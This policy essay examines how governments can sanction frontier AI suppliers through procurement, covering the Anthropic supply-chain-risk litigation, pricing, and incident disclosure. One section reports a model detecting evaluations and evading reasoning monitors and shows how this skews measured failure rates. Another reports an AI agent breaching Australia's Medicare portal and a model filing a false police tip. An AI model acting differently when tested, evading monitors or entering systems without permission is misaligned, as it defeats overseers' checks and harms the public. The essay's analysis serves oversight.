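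Excluding named people is easier still, since no agency depends on one bid writer or tax partner. GSA suspended two former WorldCom executives months before it acted against the company. But the company keeps whatever those people won for it. All three people the Air Force suspended had already left Boeing, and without the separate decision to move launches to Lockheed, their suspensions would have cost Boeing nothing.

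Waivers kept essential services running in both American cases, but they affected the penalty very differently. The Air Force announced one waiver, for a single launch, and explained why no one else could provide it. Agencies waived WorldCom's ban at least seven times in three months, mostly to extend contracts or add orders to them, and the company's sales to government hardly fell. A waiver limited to one task leaves most of the exclusion in place.

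All three firms also had outside monitors, but it is hard to tell what the monitors achieved. PwC appointed its own, the law firm Webb Henderson, to check whether it had carried out its promised reforms. The finance department relied on Webb Henderson's work while admitting that the reforms were "yet to be fully tested".

The precedents most strongly support keeping a second supplier ready, but they also show that it must be able to take over at short notice. In 2003, GSA already had Sprint, which held the other contract in the same telephone programme as WorldCom, as Route Fifty's *GSA extends WorldCom telecom contract* (2004) mentions. But an agency that used WorldCom's network could not move its lines to Sprint in a few weeks. Similarly, Lockheed had a comparable rocket but could not launch it from California.

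A useful second supplier must be able to take over the job at short notice, which usually means paying it to do some of the work all along. An agency that runs a benefits service on one company's AI model, for example, might send a tenth of the applications to another company's model and check both sets of results. The agency would pay for a second contract and a second set of tests, but it would know how well the replacement worked before needing it.

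The Air Force acted on what it had learned in 2003 by letting Lockheed prepare a launch site in California. It also had a policy of keeping both families of rockets in production. But Boeing and Lockheed then combined their launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance, which the White House listed among its plans for making the programme more efficient. The Air Force now had to buy both families of rockets from the same company.

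## Whether these tools work on frontier AI suppliers

Frontier AI suppliers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. US agencies can choose among them, but government is a small part of each company's business, and the companies know far more about their models than any agency does.

### A refund of one dollar

In 2025 GSA made deals with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave agencies access to the companies' models for $1 a year, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts*. If a chatbot bought at that price did less than the vendor promised, the agency could recover $1, or $3 with triple damages under the False Claims Act. The Act also imposes a penalty of at least $14,308 per false claim, but that is probably less than the government would spend on lawyers.

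The vendor gains much more than a dollar from an exaggerated claim. Officials who get used to a nearly free model may keep using it at a higher price, and the vendor would keep that later revenue even if it refunded the introductory price. Ask Sage, which sells AI tools through the same reseller as OpenAI and Anthropic, complained to GAO that the deals would lock agencies in. GAO dismissed its protests without considering that argument because Ask Sage would have been a subcontractor, not a bidder. A year later, agencies were struggling with "dependency on promotional pricing", according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026).

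Both companies have since switched to charging for use. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) describes OpenAI's new terms, and *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's.

| Supplier | Introductory price | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency, until 30 September 2026 | Half-price usage until the end of 2028, with no minimum spend |
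| Anthropic | $1 (per user, according to Wilkinson), until the end of October 2026 | 40% off usage, with no minimum spend |
| Google | $0.47 per agency, due to expire on 15 November 2026 | Nothing announced by late October |

When agencies pay by usage, refunds are worth claiming again. An agency that uses $2 million worth of Claude, Anthropic's model, pays $1.2 million after the discount, so triple damages could reach $3.6 million. The lack of a minimum spend may be even more useful, because an agency that finds that a claim is false can stop buying the same day, without a hearing or proof that anybody lied, if it can move its work to another model.

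Charging for use also creates a new opportunity for false claims. The companies bill by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and Wilkinson cites a complaint by the research firm Gartner that vendors are not open about how they count tokens. Billing for an inflated count would be ordinary false invoicing, which the government has long experience of pursuing, but an agency needs access to detailed usage logs to detect it.

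### The government's share of the business

A frontier supplier makes the same claims to all its customers, so a false claim can earn it far more than any one buyer can recover. Suppose a false statement about reliability brings a supplier $250 million in extra sales and $100 million in extra profit, and government agencies account for 2% of those sales. Triple damages on the agencies' $5 million would be $15 million. Even if the government were certain to win, the supplier would keep $85 million of the gain. Triple damages would cancel the gain only if agencies made up more than 13% of those sales.

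The real share is probably well below that. Anthropic estimates that its new 40% discount will save the government $1 billion, which implies that agencies would pay $1.5 billion for usage with a list price of $2.5 billion. The announcement does not give the period. Over three years, agencies would pay $500 million a year, or 1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion (an assumed round figure). Over one year, the share would be 3%. The estimate is rough, and Anthropic has an interest in advertising large savings.

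OpenAI told Will that more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT. It has waived a licence fee of $15 a month per user, which would have brought in $180 million a year from a million users. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising and depends even less on revenue from agencies.

A rich supplier can at least pay a judgment. Los Angeles could have hoped to recover only a few cents on the dollar from AllHere, the bankrupt chatbot company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, though that money would also pay for years of litigation.

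Exclusion could cost such a company much more than a refund would, because many of its private customers also work for the government. Anthropic estimated in court that a full ban on business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". By comparison, its main agreement with the Defense Department was worth up to $200 million over two years.

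### How the government excluded Anthropic

The US government has tried to exclude one frontier supplier, Anthropic, because the company refused contract terms. Nobody accused Anthropic of exaggerating what its AI could do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account, and neither side disputed most of the facts in it.

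US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

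Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military equipment. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without limits.

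Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael dated 2 March. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, with the designation complete, he sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

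### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The courts reached opposite results within a month of each other.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military purchasing law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
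| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the ban and the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Later ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September: for the government, two judges to one |
| Main reason | The government punished public criticism and gave no proper hearing | A supplier's restrictions can make it a risk, whatever its motives |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She noted that the department had granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and had recorded no supply chain concern before the dispute became public. Anthropic also gave undisputed evidence that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it. The government's lawyers then dropped the claim about interference during an operation and argued that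 Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model.

The appeals court in Washington read the 2018 law more broadly. That law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. The majority decided that "manipulate" can mean to control skilfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court. Under this reading, a company that openly forbids certain uses can be a supply chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

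The majority also found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk in its own systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. At the start of December, then, the Defense Department could keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, but the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors had no legal force.

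### How quickly agencies could leave

Some agencies dropped Claude within hours. GSA removed it from USAi, its shared AI service for agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day. The Treasury removed it by the end of the following week. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services first had to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work that used Anthropic's models.

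The Defense Department gave itself a 180-day transition. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out the contradiction in forbidding contractors to use a supposedly dangerous product while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. The long transition suggests that the military relied on Claude far more than an office that used it as a chatbot. It doesn't prove that the danger was invented, since a department may have to accept a risk until it finds a substitute.

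Contractors had the hardest job because many had built Claude into products they sold to the government. Trade associations told the court that their members had to "reengineer their government offerings" and did not know which rules applied. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. No official estimate of the total cost has appeared.

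The Justice Department later described a much narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* summarises the department's account, under which a defence contractor could still use Claude for civilian work and, under a general licence, could even use it to write software for a military system. Contractors that had already removed Claude from civilian products may not have needed to.

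Some agencies returned to Anthropic quickly. Judge Lin issued a first order 27 days after the president's post, and by April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. In October, eight months after the ban, GSA announced its 40% discount. Anthropic says that about 500 federal, state and local organisations now use Claude and that weekly users of its government version have grown about eightfold since February.

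A court had blocked most of the exclusion, so this growth shows only how weak the remainder was. It is not evidence of what a complete ban would have done, and Judge Lin gave little weight to the company's rising revenue for the same reason.

### What each side concludes about exclusion

The government starts from the premise that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. Michael told the court that, in one meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the company's limits. He added in his memo that a company executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection. An officer who is unsure whether a tool will work, or whether its maker will object, has good reason to want another one.

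When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military supplies in wartime. On this view, the exclusion worked as it should, because the department found a supplier unsuitable and had others to choose from. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours.

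Critics reply that the department could have stopped buying Claude. Judge Lin wrote that it was free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The government instead tried to cut the company off from every agency and defence contractor. CCIA calls the 2018 law, as the majority now reads it, a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". In its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

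The critics are right that these powers are easier to misuse than debarment. Debarment requires a legal cause backed by evidence and normally ends within three years. Anthropic's designation was permanent, and the company saw the reasons only after it sued. An official with a weak case against a vendor for false claims might be tempted to designate the vendor a supply chain risk instead.

The case could also discourage vendors from being honest about a product's limits. Anthropic had told a large customer that its model was not good enough for a certain job, the opposite of an overclaim, and the dispute that followed nearly cost it billions. This risk is limited because the majority objected to the restrictions, not the warning. A vendor can still tell the military that its model is unreliable for a task and leave the decision to the buyer, though a cautious company may decide it is safer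 to say nothing.

The dispute is ambiguous evidence on deterrence. Anthropic kept its limits under threat of exclusion, even though it expected to lose billions. The company said that giving them up would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. No company is that attached to a false accuracy figure, so the same threat might easily persuade a supplier to correct its advertising.

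The threat of a ban would have to be believable, though. An agency that relies on a model for daily work will hesitate to ban its maker over one exaggerated figure. Officials returned to Anthropic within weeks for a model that could find security flaws, which suggests that they value capability enough to overlook a dispute.

### Testing a model that may recognise the test

An agency that cannot credibly threaten a large supplier depends more on checking the supplier's claims. The Defense Department's arrangement with Anthropic shows how a buyer can deal with models that change. The department received a fixed copy of each model. The department and its cloud providers tested the copy before approving it for use, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests. Anthropic could not update the copy afterwards, and any new model had to go through the same process.

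A test result for a fixed copy of a model stays valid for as long as the agency uses that copy. Most buyers of an online service get no such guarantee. But an agency with a fixed copy goes without improvements until it has tested the next version.

Fixed copies do not help if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting evaluations than its predecessor, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, another 2026 article by Mowshowitz. In some tests it was also better at evading software that monitors a model's reasoning.

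Suppose a model breaks an agency's privacy rules in 10% of real cases but only 1% of cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, the agency will measure a failure rate of 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%). Running four times as many test cases would make the agency more confident in that figure without correcting it.

In this example, the vendor can truthfully report 2.8% from its own tests, and an agency that repeats them will get the same result. The figure becomes an overclaim only when the vendor presents it as the rate to expect in ordinary use.

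Agencies can get around a model's ability to recognize tests by checking completed work. If staff select 400 real cases a month after the model handled them, the model could not have identified those cases in advance. The agency has to accept some real errors while it collects the evidence, so it should start with work where mistakes are easy to reverse. Test recognition also probably matters less for simple accuracy than for conduct. If a model lacks the information to apply a pension rule, detecting a test won't help it answer correctly, but it could lead the model to withhold private data it would otherwise share.

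None of this reveals what is happening inside the model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Judge Lin noted that the government accepted that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. If opacity were enough to justify exclusion, the government would have to exclude all the frontier suppliers.

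### Understatement and late disclosure

Most procurement sanctions apply to suppliers that overstate what their AI can do. A frontier supplier can also mislead a government by understating what its AI is doing or by reporting problems late.

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI speeds up AI research and more powerful models arrive before anyone has adequate safeguards. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with the research. METR separately reviewed the company's August risk report and found that the report had understated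 this acceleration.

A risk report that understates a danger can overstate safety, but it would be hard to punish through procurement. METR's finding does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since two careful groups can read the same uncertain data differently. The False Claims Act also requires a false statement that matters to a payment, and a public risk report is not a bid or an invoice. Even GSA's clause for language models requires notice only when a change makes a model worse, not when a model becomes more powerful than its maker has admitted.

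An agency could close part of that gap by making the risk report a contract document. The supplier would certify that the report was accurate on the date of sale and promise to correct it when its own evidence changed. Someone would still have to check the report, and METR could do so only because Anthropic let it see internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. A buyer reading the public version would have to take METR's word for much of it.

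Late disclosure has already affected a government. In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

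Anthropic has had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In July one of its models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police treated it as spam, but objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Neither government was acting as a customer when this happened, and a government can only sanction a supplier for breach of contract if the contract covers the conduct. The closest provision in Australia's standard terms is the "Significant Event" clause at issue in the Deloitte case. If OpenAI held a contract with that clause, it might well have had to report the breach of a health portal, but the clause sets no penalty.

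Australia is not known to have responded with a procurement measure, such as excluding OpenAI from federal contracts or requiring faster notice from AI suppliers. The planned crackdown that Information Age describes could still lead to one. A useful contract term would require a frontier supplier to notify the government within 72 hours of any incident in which its AI entered a public system without permission, even if the system was unrelated to the contract.

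The deadline should not depend entirely on when the company notices an incident. If OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only in September, a 72-hour rule that began at discovery would have excused the whole delay. The contract could require minimum monitoring and treat an incident that goes unnoticed for three months as a breach of contract in itself.

### Regulators, investors and private customers

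Frontier suppliers may have more to fear from institutions whose penalties cover a supplier's whole business. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies in a consumer protection inquiry. The subpoenas reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models.

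An FTC order can restrict what a company tells all its customers, as the order against Evolv did for its weapons scanners. This makes an order more suitable than a refund when a supplier repeats a claim to thousands of buyers. But Evolv kept the money it had already earned, and an inquiry does not establish wrongdoing. The FTC is also part of the same government that tried to ban Anthropic, so its motives are open to some of the same suspicion.

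Securities law puts more pressure on a company that sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first share sale, on 26 October. US law lets investors sue a company over false statements of material fact in such a document and, unlike most procurement sanctions, over material omissions. Investors generally do not have to show that the company meant to deceive them.

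The sums are also much larger. If a company sold $10 billion of shares and the price fell by 5% when the truth came out, investors could claim about $500 million. In the earlier example, triple damages on an agency's $1.2 million of usage were $3.6 million.

Companies seem to write differently for investors. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed so far. The timing does not prove that METR's work or the fear of lawsuits prompted the statement, but omitting it from a securities filing could have been costly.

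The prospectus also lists government actions as a risk to the business. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports warnings about lost revenue, disruption and damage to the company's reputation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists the Pentagon dispute among the risks. Lawyers list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these warnings do not show how much the company worries about exclusion.

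Securities law is of little use to public buyers because it protects investors. An exaggerated accuracy figure can raise sales and profits, and shareholders are harmed only if someone exposes it. If they then sue, the agency that bought the product gets nothing from the lawsuit.

Private customers could have more influence on a frontier supplier, since they provide most of its revenue. They already pay attention to government action. After the ban, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, although few of them can have had any connection with the reason for the ban. A published government test that contradicted a supplier's accuracy claim would give customers a better reason to worry.

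They could also copy the government's contract terms. In the earlier example, a false claim brought in $250 million in sales and $100 million in profit, and triple damages for agencies that made 2% of the purchases recovered only $15 million. If buyers that made 40% of the purchases had contracts that refunded the price after a failed accuracy test, their refunds alone would equal the supplier's $100 million profit, and no one would have to prove fraud.

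A small firm has little chance of getting a large developer to change its standard terms. GSA has more bargaining power, and a supplier that agrees to live testing and to notifying GSA of model changes will find it harder to tell a bank that such terms are impossible.
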